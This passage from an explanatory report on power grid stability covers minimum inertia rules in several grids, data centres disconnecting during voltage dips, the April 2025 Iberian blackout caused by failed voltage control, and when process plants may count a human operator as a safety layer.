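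Twice the inertia would have given load shedding roughly two-thirds of a second to act, which might have been enough. Correct wind farm settings would have helped more, because the link would probably have stayed in service. The state government afterwards limited imports over the link so that losing it would not make frequency change faster than 3 Hz per second. With 3 GW·s of stored energy, that allows an import of only 360 MW. Operators now had to decide how much to import when scheduling, before a storm, because nobody could make that decision during one.

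### How Texas sets its minimum

ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018, last revised December 2024) explains how the Texas grid operator chose its minimum inertia of 100 GW·s. Some large customers sell a reserve service in which relays disconnect them at 59.7 Hz, and the disconnection takes about 0.416 seconds. General load shedding starts at 59.3 Hz. If inertia is so low that frequency falls from 59.7 to 59.3 Hz in less than 0.416 seconds, relays cut off homes before disconnecting the paid customers has any effect.

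ERCOT assumed that the grid loses 2,805 MW, the output of its two largest units. It simulated six levels of inertia between 108 and 224 GW·s and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, frequency crosses the gap in 0.416 seconds at 99 GW·s, which ERCOT rounded up to a minimum of 100. This minimum is below every level that ERCOT simulated, so it depends on extrapolating the curve. The simple formula gives a lower figure of 88 GW·s.

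Operators have far more than 0.416 seconds to keep inertia above the limit, because inertia changes over hours as wind, sunshine and demand change. The inertia reading on their screens turns yellow below 120 GW·s, orange below 110 and red at 100. Below 105 GW·s they start extra generators, beginning with reserve units that add about 4 GW·s and ending with any plant that can start within an hour. They also have a tool that forecasts inertia 24 hours ahead. The lowest level up to 2024 was 109 GW·s, in March 2021. ERCOT expects inertia to fall to between 96 and 108 GW·s at times of low demand and strong wind by the end of 2027, so its operators may soon have to enforce the minimum.

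The required inertia depends heavily on the speed of the devices. ERCOT calculates that 73 GW·s would be enough if the customers paid to disconnect did so in 0.25 seconds. Moving the start of load shedding to 59.1 Hz would allow 75 GW·s, and both changes together would allow 57 GW·s.

### Britain, Ireland and Australia

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a cut in minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GW·s on 28 May 2026 in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). Replacing old loss-of-mains settings, which tripped small generators at 0.125 Hz per second in 2019, helped make this possible. At 102 GW·s, a loss of 510 MW makes frequency change at that rate, while reaching the new setting of 1 Hz per second takes a loss of about 4,100 MW. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) estimates that at most 126 MW of generation still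 has the old setting.

NESO planned to hold the minimum inertia at 110 GW·s for at least ten weeks before lowering it, so that every control-room team would work with that limit for two weeks. When inertia falls short in real time, operators usually order conventional generators to start, which also adds power that the grid may not need. In August, NESO (2026) proposed paying for machines that supply inertia without generating power, at no more than 30 minutes' notice.

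Ireland's grid is much smaller. ERCOT's comparison of national grids, which it has not updated since the paper's early versions, gives a minimum inertia of 20 GW·s and a largest loss of 500 MW. At that inertia, the loss would make frequency fall by about 0.6 Hz per second. In March 2026 the all-island market's regulators approved the purchase of a further 14 GW·s of inertia from low-carbon sources in the SEM Committee's *Low Carbon Inertia Services (LCIS) Procurement Phase 2 Decision Paper (SEM-26-011)* (2026).

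Australia sets limits by region because a state can be cut off from the rest of the grid, as South Australia was. Since 2023, its frequency standard has limited the rate of change on the mainland to 1 Hz per second after an ordinary failure. Its market also buys reserves that respond within one second. Kërçi and colleagues describe a day in August 2018 when Queensland and South Australia separated from the rest of the grid. AEMO concluded that a decline in primary control had also left the grid less able to stop cascading failures, and Australia made primary control mandatory for generators in 2020.

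### What can stand in for a heavy rotor?

The closest substitute is a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine with no turbine. It releases energy as soon as the grid slows, without measuring anything. South Australia had installed four by 2021, which together store 4.4 GW·s, more than the whole state had stored on the day of the blackout. Condensers cost money to build and keep turning, and like other rotating machines they can swing against the rest of the grid after a fault.

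Fast frequency response usually comes from batteries, which measure frequency and change their output to correct it. Britain's service, Dynamic Containment, must start within 0.55 seconds and can take one second to deliver fully. In a June 2025 event, NESO recorded a battery responding considerably faster. Wind turbines can also release energy from their spinning blades, but their output may then fall below its earlier level while the blades regain speed, at a bad time for the grid.

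The main difficulty with fast response is measuring frequency quickly and accurately. A device that checks only a few cycles of the voltage wave can mistake a nearby fault for a change in frequency, but a longer check delays the response. NESO has no common standard for how batteries measure frequency, but it is writing one because different methods can add delay or noise.

Too much fast reserve can also make frequency overshoot. ERCOT found that on a low-inertia night it could use at most 450 MW of reserve triggered at 59.85 Hz, because a larger amount would push frequency above 60.09 Hz. Concentrating the reserve in one large battery is also risky because that battery may fail when the grid needs it. ERCOT (2025) therefore recommended that no single resource provide more than 157 MW of one type of primary reserve.

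Grid-forming inverters avoid part of the measurement problem. An ordinary inverter follows the grid's voltage wave and feeds in current in step with it. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave. When the grid slows, that wave gets ahead of the grid's, and power flows out within milliseconds, much as it would from a rotor. But the electronics can carry little more than their rated current, so the support stops growing when the inverter reaches its limit. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, the regional reliability body, describes a Texas rule that requires this capability, within the inverter's current limit, from batteries with connection agreements dated 1 April 2026 or later.

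Inverters can also interact with each other and with a weak network in ways that cause oscillations. Texas RE counted 24 oscillation events involving inverter-based plants in 2025, all of them local. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reports that simulations of one weak area showed sustained oscillations after two successive failures. Replacing ordinary batteries with a grid-forming one roughly tripled the stability limit, but ERCOT used generic settings, and a manufacturer's actual controls may behave differently.

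### Can fast response replace inertia?

NESO's case for the lower British minimum rests on these estimates:

| Minimum inertia | Expected fall below 49.2 Hz | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GW·s | Once in 7.4 years | £524 million |
| 120 GW·s | Once in 7.3 years | £266 million |
| 102 GW·s | Once in 7.2 years | £170 million |
| 102 GW·s, with 200 MW more fast response | Once in 23 years | £173 million |

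The first three risks are almost identical, largely because NESO assumes that it buys enough Dynamic Containment at each level to cover the loss of any single unit. The table therefore shows how cheaply batteries can cover such a loss if they perform as expected. There is some evidence that they do. NESO's model closely reproduced the frequency recorded on 14 March 2025, even though NESO assumes that every battery responds as slowly as its contract allows. NESO also assumes that the largest multiple failures happen once in 30 years, although based on its records the rate appears to be once in 272 years.

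Battery capacity in Texas grew from 1,300 MW at the end of 2021 to more than 17,000 MW at the end of 2025, and Texas RE reports that frequency now stops falling sooner, and at a higher level, after a supply loss of the same size.

The strongest objections concern what NESO's model leaves out. It treats Britain as a single point with one frequency, but the frequency near a fault can change much faster than the national average, and relays respond to what they measure locally. Companies that answered the consultations also worried about oscillations, which NESO considered outside the scope of its analysis. Bell's *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), commissioned by Ofgem, judged that the factors NESO considered were mostly reasonable, but that it had not presented the evidence clearly enough to give others confidence in the level of risk. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control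 Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) sent the proposal back in December for more detail on the assumptions. When Ofgem approved it five months later, the minimum was the same, but NESO had explained its model and doubled the trial period.

The evidence supports replacing part of a large grid's inertia with batteries, but not removing the minimum, because even ERCOT's most favourable combination of faster relays and lower thresholds needs 57 GW·s. Inertia also doesn't protect against every kind of collapse, and more of it would not have prevented the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grid in April 2025.

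### Data centres that disconnect themselves

The same formula applies when a grid loses demand, except that frequency rises. This has become a practical problem because data centres switch to batteries and diesel generators when the grid's voltage dips.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Breakers cleared the fault, then automatically reconnected the line several times in case the fault had gone, as it does after most lightning strikes. This fault remained, so the line produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that many data centres counted the dips and disconnected from the grid after three within a minute. The wind farms in South Australia had a similar counter.

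Grid operators unexpectedly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the eastern North American grid is very large, and it returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose by up to 7 percent, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. Most of the lost demand stayed disconnected for hours because the counting scheme leaves reconnection to staff at each site.

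A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the account of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and many neighbouring states, and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. A conductor pulled out of its fitting, and relays cleared each fault within 50 milliseconds, as designed. Data centres drawing nearly 3,000 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later the high voltage caused about 1,000 MW more to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought its area control error back within limits in nine of the 30 minutes that the rules allow.

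Those nine minutes were enough because the grid was large. In Texas, with inertia at its minimum of 100 GW·s, a sudden loss of 3,800 MW of demand would raise frequency by more than 1 Hz per second. The data centres' protection and the relays on the line both worked as their owners intended. But PJM's operating committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, argued that the sites were "disconnecting too early" after a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

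Six days before the July event, FERC had ordered NERC to write mandatory standards by 31 December (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The proposed rules passed their final industry ballot in October. They cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

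NERC's first rules cover connection requirements and the data planners need to model these sites. They do not set the depth or length of voltage dip that a data centre must tolerate, and Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. Texas has moved faster. Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that ERCOT proposed a rule on tolerating dips in November 2025, and that a year later the first sites built to the state's new standard were about to open. Cooper runs a company that sells equipment to such sites, and so has an interest in strict rules.

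## Why did manual voltage control fail in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025?

The feedback between rising voltage and disconnecting data centres in Virginia did little harm because the surrounding grid was so large. On 28 April 2025, a similar feedback among power stations blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in under 90 seconds, cutting off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which summarises the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, describes it as the first European blackout of its kind. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but much of it was off, and operators had to switch it on by hand.

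### What sets the voltage

Voltage depends mainly on reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains reactive power using a coil and a capacitor. A coil stores energy in a magnetic field and gives it back twice in every cycle of the current. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, but stores energy while the coil gives it back. Reactive power, expressed in megavars (MVAr), measures this back-and-forth movement of energy. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. Consumption lowers the voltage and production raises it.

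A transmission line does both. Its capacitance produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate, while its inductance consumes an amount that grows with the square of the current. Take a 400 kV line 100 kilometres long, with typical values of 60 MVAr produced and an inductive reactance X of 30 ohms. Carrying 600 MW, it consumes

Q = X · P² / V² = 30 × 600² / 400² ≈ 68 MVAr

and so absorbs 8 MVAr on balance. At 300 MW it consumes only 17 MVAr, and the surplus of 43 MVAr pushes the voltage up. Anything that unloads the lines therefore raises the voltage, which is why operators often disconnect some lines at night.

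Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, because moving it along a line takes a voltage difference of roughly Q · X / V between the ends. Drawing 150 MVAr out of a region through the example line would require the far end to be about 11 kV lower, or 34 kV lower if the line were 300 kilometres long. A coil in Galicia can therefore do little for the voltage in Granada, whereas a governor in Portugal can help after a generator fails in Poland.

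### Which devices waited for a person

| Device | What it can do | What controlled it in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric generators | Absorb or produce reactive power smoothly | An automatic regulator, following a target from Red Eléctrica |
| Shunt reactors (large coils connected to the grid) | Absorb reactive power in fixed steps | Operators, by hand |
| Lightly loaded lines | Raise the voltage when connected | Operators, by hand |
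| Transformers with adjustable ratios | Shift voltage between networks | Some automatic, with deliberate delays; others by hand |
| Wind and solar plants | Absorb or produce reactive power through their inverters | A fixed formula that ignored the voltage |

The formula in the last row is a fixed power factor, so each plant absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the real power it generated, up to about 0.2 MVAr per megawatt. If its output fell, its absorption fell too, even when the grid needed more. In Portugal, by contrast, renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage.

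Almost every other grid with a large share of renewables gave up the fixed power factor ten to twenty years ago, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI is an American research institute, and two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. Both are parties to the dispute over who caused the blackout, so the review's criticisms of Red Eléctrica call for some caution. Less contentiously, the review reports that conventional generators were the only devices in central and southern Spain that could adjust reactive power smoothly and automatically.

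Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage on 28 April, the lowest number of 2025, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. One station had become unavailable the night before, and its replacement did not connect in time.

### The half hour before the collapse

Voltages had been swinging since the morning. Around 10:30 they rose high enough for protection to disconnect some large customers. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines.

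Power flows then oscillated twice. The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with a swing every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced it to inverter controls in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, with a swing roughly every five seconds, as generators in Iberia sped up and slowed down against those in eastern Europe.

Automatic stabilisers on generators can counter such swings one at a time, which an operator can't do, but some large Spanish units had none. Operators followed a protocol agreed between the French and Spanish grid operators to change the conditions that sustained the swings. They reconnected ten lines, which reduced the load on every line. They reduced exports to France by cutting output in the south, which reduced the load further and made the plants absorb less reactive power. They also disconnected some shunt reactors,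 because the voltage had dipped during the swings. All three steps raised the voltage afterwards.

A fourth step was to hold the direct-current link to France at constant power. This did not directly affect voltage, but it kept the link exporting while Spain ran short of generation.

The expert panel judged that the measures had worked, since by 12:32 the swings had subsided and the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV. But EPRI estimated that damping during the oscillations was close to zero and argued that operators had treated the symptoms. It would have started hydroelectric plants, which connect quickly and can damp swings and control voltage at the same time. That would have been a better use of the half hour if suitable plants were available, though EPRI acknowledged that no public report had explained why operators did not use them.

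In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, the operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south. They said the market's dispatch order, which ranks plants by price, was an obstacle to getting more. So they recognised the weakness but did not correct it while there was time to start a power station.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
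| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and small wind and solar units disconnect or reduce theirs | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | Many more plants |
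| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, completing the separation | |

The panel could not explain every loss in the first minute. Some renewable plants cut their output quickly when market prices turned negative, and Spain had no general limit on how fast they could do so. Demand on the transmission grid also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels shut down automatically as the voltage rose.

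Losing 500 MW of generation that runs at a fixed power factor removes up to 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption and also reduces the load on the lines. The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). Each loss therefore raised the voltage at the remaining plants, and the next group tripped.

The 400 kV side of that transformer was at only 417.9 kV, within normal limits. According to EPRI, the voltage rose too fast for the transformer's automatic adjustment. In places, the voltage on the 400 kV network rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. With a fixed ratio, a transformer turns this into a rise of about 8 kV on its 220 kV side. The mechanism that corrects the ratio waits before each step to limit wear, while the overvoltage relay acts much sooner. If EPRI is right, both slow automatic equipment and slow manual switching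 contributed to the first trip.

### The time available for manual switching

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use. The panel concluded that operators could not connect the rest in time, because manual switching takes processing time.

Operators had 57 seconds to act before the transformer tripped, counting from 12:32:00, when the voltage started its last climb. The steep rise near Granada began at about 12:32:20, so an operator who noticed it immediately had about 37 seconds before the trip and about 56 seconds before the losses at Badajoz. After that, whole groups of plants failed within a second or so of each other.

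In that time an operator had to notice the rise, decide that it would continue, choose a reactor close enough to help, check that connecting it would not pull the voltage too low, and send the command. The check mattered because operators had disconnected reactors only minutes earlier in response to low voltage during the oscillations.

The operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they had requested from generators and what the generators delivered, according to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings. Control rooms also rely on software that calculates what would happen if the next grid element failed. It typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, so after a quick series of switching actions its latest results describe an earlier state of the grid. EPRI noted that no report had documented which tools Red Eléctrica used, but any tool on that schedule would have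 needed several minutes, and the operators had less than one.

Automatic switching might have held the voltage down. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. France has automated about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. In the first minute in Spain, output cuts at large plants removed up to 100 MVAr of absorption, less than the 150 MVAr that one large reactor can absorb. A few reactors in the right places, connecting themselves after a few seconds, might have been enough.

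Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had operated correctly, and that such fixed devices cannot replace the continuous control that generators were required to provide. This argument is good for the last few seconds, when the voltage was changing faster than switching reactors in steps could sensibly follow. It is weaker for the first 57 seconds, when the voltage was rising more slowly and the reactors were idle.

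The generators' own regulators were fast enough, but several stations absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica had asked for. Spanish rules accepted a generator's service if it complied in 75 percent of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss three of the twelve samples and still comply. The whole collapse took 84 seconds, less than one sampling interval, so the rule could not measure how quickly a generator responded. The panel found that some generators had not met even this standard and faced no penalty for missing it.

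### Why load shedding and inertia did not help

Automatic load shedding ran from 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 in both countries, and the panel found that it worked as designed. Its relays respond to low frequency, but the frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected the power stations. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because it removed equipment that consumed reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the collapse.

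More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency without lowering the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion, based on simulations, that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". The connection between two regions keeps their generators in step through synchronising torque, a pull on any that run ahead or fall behind. The cascade weakened that pull too quickly for extra inertia to matter. Red Eléctrica also pointed out that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

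### A narrow margin

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection was at most 5 kV. A voltage rising 15 kV in 30 seconds would cross that margin in at most ten seconds, whereas it would take 30 seconds to rise from 420 kV, the usual European limit, to 435 kV.

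Badly set relays did more immediate harm on 28 April than Spain's higher voltage limit. The grid was below 420 kV when the last rise began, so the higher limit had not directly used up the margin. Spanish transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, yet more than 2,000 MW had already tripped. Some owners had set their overvoltage protection below the required level, and some relays acted without delay. According to EPRI (2025), a typical setting for wind and solar plants on the 400 kV grid is about 1.11 times the nominal voltage, or 444 kV, for about a second. Portugal, with a limit of 420 kV, lost no generation before 12:33:18.

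### Recommendations and what followed

The panel published 22 recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically, keep enough reactive reserve and display the remaining reserve in real time. Generators should control voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed power factor, and Spain should keep to the 420 kV limit. Owners and grid operators should check relay settings, and new defence plans should detect fast changes in voltage as well as in frequency. Load-shedding relays should also avoid disconnecting districts that are exporting solar power, a problem seen in Britain in 2019. The recommendations are voluntary, and monitoring whether they are followed was outside the panel's task.

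Two of the panel's recommendations amend advice that followed a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, so European grid operators had some warning about voltage.

In October 2025, before the final report, Red Eléctrica started authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026. Until enough of these plants do so, the alternative is to run more conventional power stations, which is expensive. In November 2026 Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84 percent, partly because it had relied heavily on gas plants to stabilise the grid (Economía Digital, *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026).

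Restoration has had less attention. Spain took up to 16 hours to recover, and attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. The panel wants realistic restart tests every three years. In October 2026, CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

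### Who was responsible?

The panel did not assign liability, and the parties have blamed each other. Red Eléctrica says conventional generators failed to provide the voltage control that the rules required. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the utilities' association, Aelec, says Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the least conventional generation of the year and ignored repeated warnings. The Spanish government has rejected claims that its reliance on renewables exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

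The evidence supports each side's main factual claim. Generators provided less voltage control than they should have, and Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of them to allow for a shortfall. The government is right that renewable plants can control voltage, as they do in Portugal, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for regulatory approval to close it.

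In April 2026 CNMC, which had itself confirmed that the voltage could occasionally reach 435 kV, opened cases against Red Eléctrica and the large utilities. By June the possible fines came to €558 million, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). The first proposed fines, which CNMC had calculated by 3 December, are for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). CNMC expects to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's, the most important, until last.

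### North Macedonia, three weeks later

High voltage caused another blackout at 04:59 on 18 May 2025, in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's operators had been running the grid above its 420 kV limit. Overvoltage then tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks, and the 110 kV network collapsed. The country lost about 79 percent of its load, and its grid operator, MEPSO, restored supply by 07:47.

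ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025) records that neighbouring Bulgaria spent eight hours of that day in an alert state because of high voltage in its west. North Macedonia's operators therefore probably had much longer to act than Spain's, but they seem to have lacked the equipment to bring the voltage down. Automatic switching would have done little for a grid with too few reactors. MEPSO is adding a 150 MVAr reactor at its Dubrovo substation, which AEA, an Albanian energy association, expects to be ready by 2027.

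## When may a plant count a human operator as a safeguard?

Spain's defence against high voltage depended partly on operators who had less than a minute to respond. If engineers at refineries and chemical plants want to count an operator as a safeguard, they have to compare the time available with the time required, in writing and before anything goes wrong. They also have to estimate numerically how often the operator will fail.

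### Layers of protection

Consider a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the temperature rises until the vessel ruptures. A plant can have four kinds of safeguard against this:

- **The control system** adjusts the cooling valve continuously and corrects ordinary disturbances.
- **An alarm** tells an operator to act, for example by opening an emergency cooling valve.
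- **A safety instrumented system**, with its own sensors, logic and valves, stops the reaction automatically when the temperature reaches a preset trip point.
- **A relief device**, such as a spring-loaded valve, opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high.

The main international standard on this question is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems in the process industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), an identical edition of its first part, defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk, and a person's response can qualify. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A safety instrumented system at integrity level 1 fails on 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands, and one at level 2 fails on 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

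Engineers combine the layers by multiplication, in a method they call layer of protection analysis. Suppose the control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. (IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume a rate better than about once in 11 years for an ordinary control system.) The operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, the safety instrumented system fails once in 100 demands, and the vessel has no relief device big enough to help:

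0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 ruptures a year

With the operator, the expected rate is one rupture in 10,000 years, compared with one in 1,000 years without. A site with 50 such vessels would have a rupture on average every 200 years with the operator and every 20 years without. To make up for the missing operator, the owner would need an automatic system that fails only once in 1,000 demands, which is the lowest failure rate that level 2 covers.

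### How much time does the alarm leave?

A plant can count on the operator to reduce risk by a factor of ten only if the response finishes in time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the standard's definition of process safety time: the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. This period depends only on the process, so a better alarm or a quicker operator does not change it. The operator has only the part that remains when the alarm sounds.

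Suppose the vessel normally runs at 120 °C, the alarm sounds at 140 °C, the automatic trip acts at 170 °C and the vessel ruptures at 180 °C.

| Event | Temperature | Time after cooling fails, at 2 °C a minute | Time after cooling fails, at 4 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 140 °C | 10 min | 5 min |
| Automatic trip | 170 °C | 25 min | 12.5 min |
| Rupture | 180 °C | 30 min | 15 min |

At 2 °C a minute the process safety time is 30 minutes, but the operator has only 20. Suppose the response takes 15 minutes: one to notice the alarm, ten to work out what is wrong, and four for the operator to open the emergency valve and the temperature to stop rising. The response is then complete just as the trip acts, with five minutes left if the trip fails.

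If the temperature rises 4 °C a minute, the same response ends five minutes after the rupture. The engineer can then no longer count the operator as a safeguard, and the estimated accident rate rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 years, even though the alarm, the staff and their training are the same. An earlier alarm would not solve the problem, because to leave 15 minutes it would have to sound 60 °C below the rupture point. That is the normal operating temperature, so the alarm would sound continuously.

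Many real reactions speed up as they heat, which can leave the operator less time. If the temperature is rising at 2 °C a minute when the alarm sounds, and the rate doubles with every further 10 °C, the operator has less than seven minutes instead of 20.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, therefore check the simple division of distance by speed with a simulation of the plant. They measure from the alarm but still call the result the process safety time, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the engineer started measuring. One of their alarms, on a gas compressor in a xylene plant, sounded 40 °C below the design limit, the same gap as in the example above. When they cut off the refrigerant in the simulation, the temperature rose from the alarm point to the limit in well under 20 minutes. The alarms for high pressure and low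 liquid level in a distillation column also left too little time, and they concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a safety layer.

### What the plant has to show

Although an automatic trip is faster, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Their paper and the official guidance largely agree on when a plant may count an operator as a safeguard.

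The first condition is independence. An operator whose mistake started the trouble does not count as the safeguard against it, because the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may persist. The alarm should not share a sensor with a control loop whose failure it is meant to catch, or with the safety instrumented system. If one control failure in 20 also silences the alarm, an operator who otherwise misses one alarm in ten fails to respond to 14.5 percent of control failures.

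The alarm must also be easy to notice and interpret. IEC 62682, the standard for managing alarms in the process industry, requires companies to sort alarms into classes, with extra training, testing and documentation for the important ones. Flooding operators with alarms makes every alarm less effective. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper, recommends assuming a failure probability of at least 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed its alarms and measured how well the alarm system performs.

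To count as a safeguard, operators need a written response, enough time to carry it out, and training. IEC (2003) asks for all three in the guidance volume to the first edition of IEC 61511, even when a plant claims only a modest risk reduction. Bridges and colleagues add that the plant should test the response regularly. They exclude any fault that operators would have to diagnose from scratch.

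A plant that meets these conditions can normally claim a tenfold reduction in risk. For any larger reduction, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the alarm and the operator together as a full safety instrumented function. IEC 61511 then applies in full, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*. The second edition also calls for a formal human reliability analysis.

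Larger claims are possible in theory but hard to support. HSE takes 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care. The equipment can also fail. In the 2013 paper's examples, the sensor, display and valve had a combined failure probability of 0.045 per demand with ordinary hardware and 0.024 with safety-rated hardware, so the safeguard as a whole would not reach 0.01 even if the operator never made a mistake.

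### What drills can prove

Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies. In each drill, a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes. The operators had between 10 and 30 minutes to respond, and none failed.

The 98 drills covered 12 different alarms, and some alarms had only five drills. If the drills were all alike, they would show with 95 percent confidence that operators fail less than about 3 percent of the time, but five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent. It takes 29 drills without a failure to show with the same confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten for a particular alarm. The card also meant that nobody had to notice an alarm in the middle of other work.

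The same paper offers a calculation for plants without enough drills. It starts from a very low error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by a factor for how often each operator practises, including real alarms:

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1,000)²

where n is the number of practices a year. One practice a year gives a failure probability of about 0.022. The method then multiplies by factors for working conditions. Slight fatigue doubles the result, and a response that needs coordination without a standard for spoken messages triples it, which brings it to 0.13, too high for any credit. Two practices a year bring it down to 0.087.

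A procedure that is missing or no more than 75 percent accurate multiplies the result by 20, raising the original 0.022 to 0.44. Bridges and colleagues say procedures this poor are normal in the process industry. They sell this kind of assessment, and the formula is more precise than anyone's knowledge of human error, but it shows why a trained operator without a good written response is a weak safeguard.

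### Where do 10, 20 and 30 minutes come from?

The IEC's 2003 guidance asks for sufficient time without saying how much. The figures in common use come from other places.

The ten-minute figure comes from research on nuclear control rooms. In 1983 Alan Swain, an American specialist in human error, published curves for the chance that a crew has diagnosed a fault by a given time. Bridges and colleagues cite him for a 90 percent chance after 10 minutes and 99 percent after 40, and say this is why analysts usually allow ten minutes for a decision. They accept five minutes in simple plants. Between the alarm and the point of no return, they want more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and more than five if the operator can respond from the control room.

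*Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the safety consultancy exida, gives a failure probability of 0.1 for a trained operator who always monitors the process, has clear indications and has more than 20 minutes to respond. According to Akintoye and Harrow, the alarm guide EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial equipment users, recommends 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm.

Thirty minutes is also a common limit in nuclear design, but there it is the period in which the designer assumes that nobody does anything useful, so automatic systems have to handle the accident alone. Safety analyses for American boiling-water reactors have traditionally assumed 10 minutes without operator action, and German and British rules use 30. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first issued in 1984, made the period depend on the type of event. Some newer reactors can cool themselves for 72 hours without an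 operator.

Swain's curves show how much protection the thresholds give, though they rest largely on expert judgment rather than measurements. The standard curve in his handbook is more optimistic than the figures that Bridges and colleagues cite. The last column below comes from fitting the nuclear power field's formula for crew response times to those figures.

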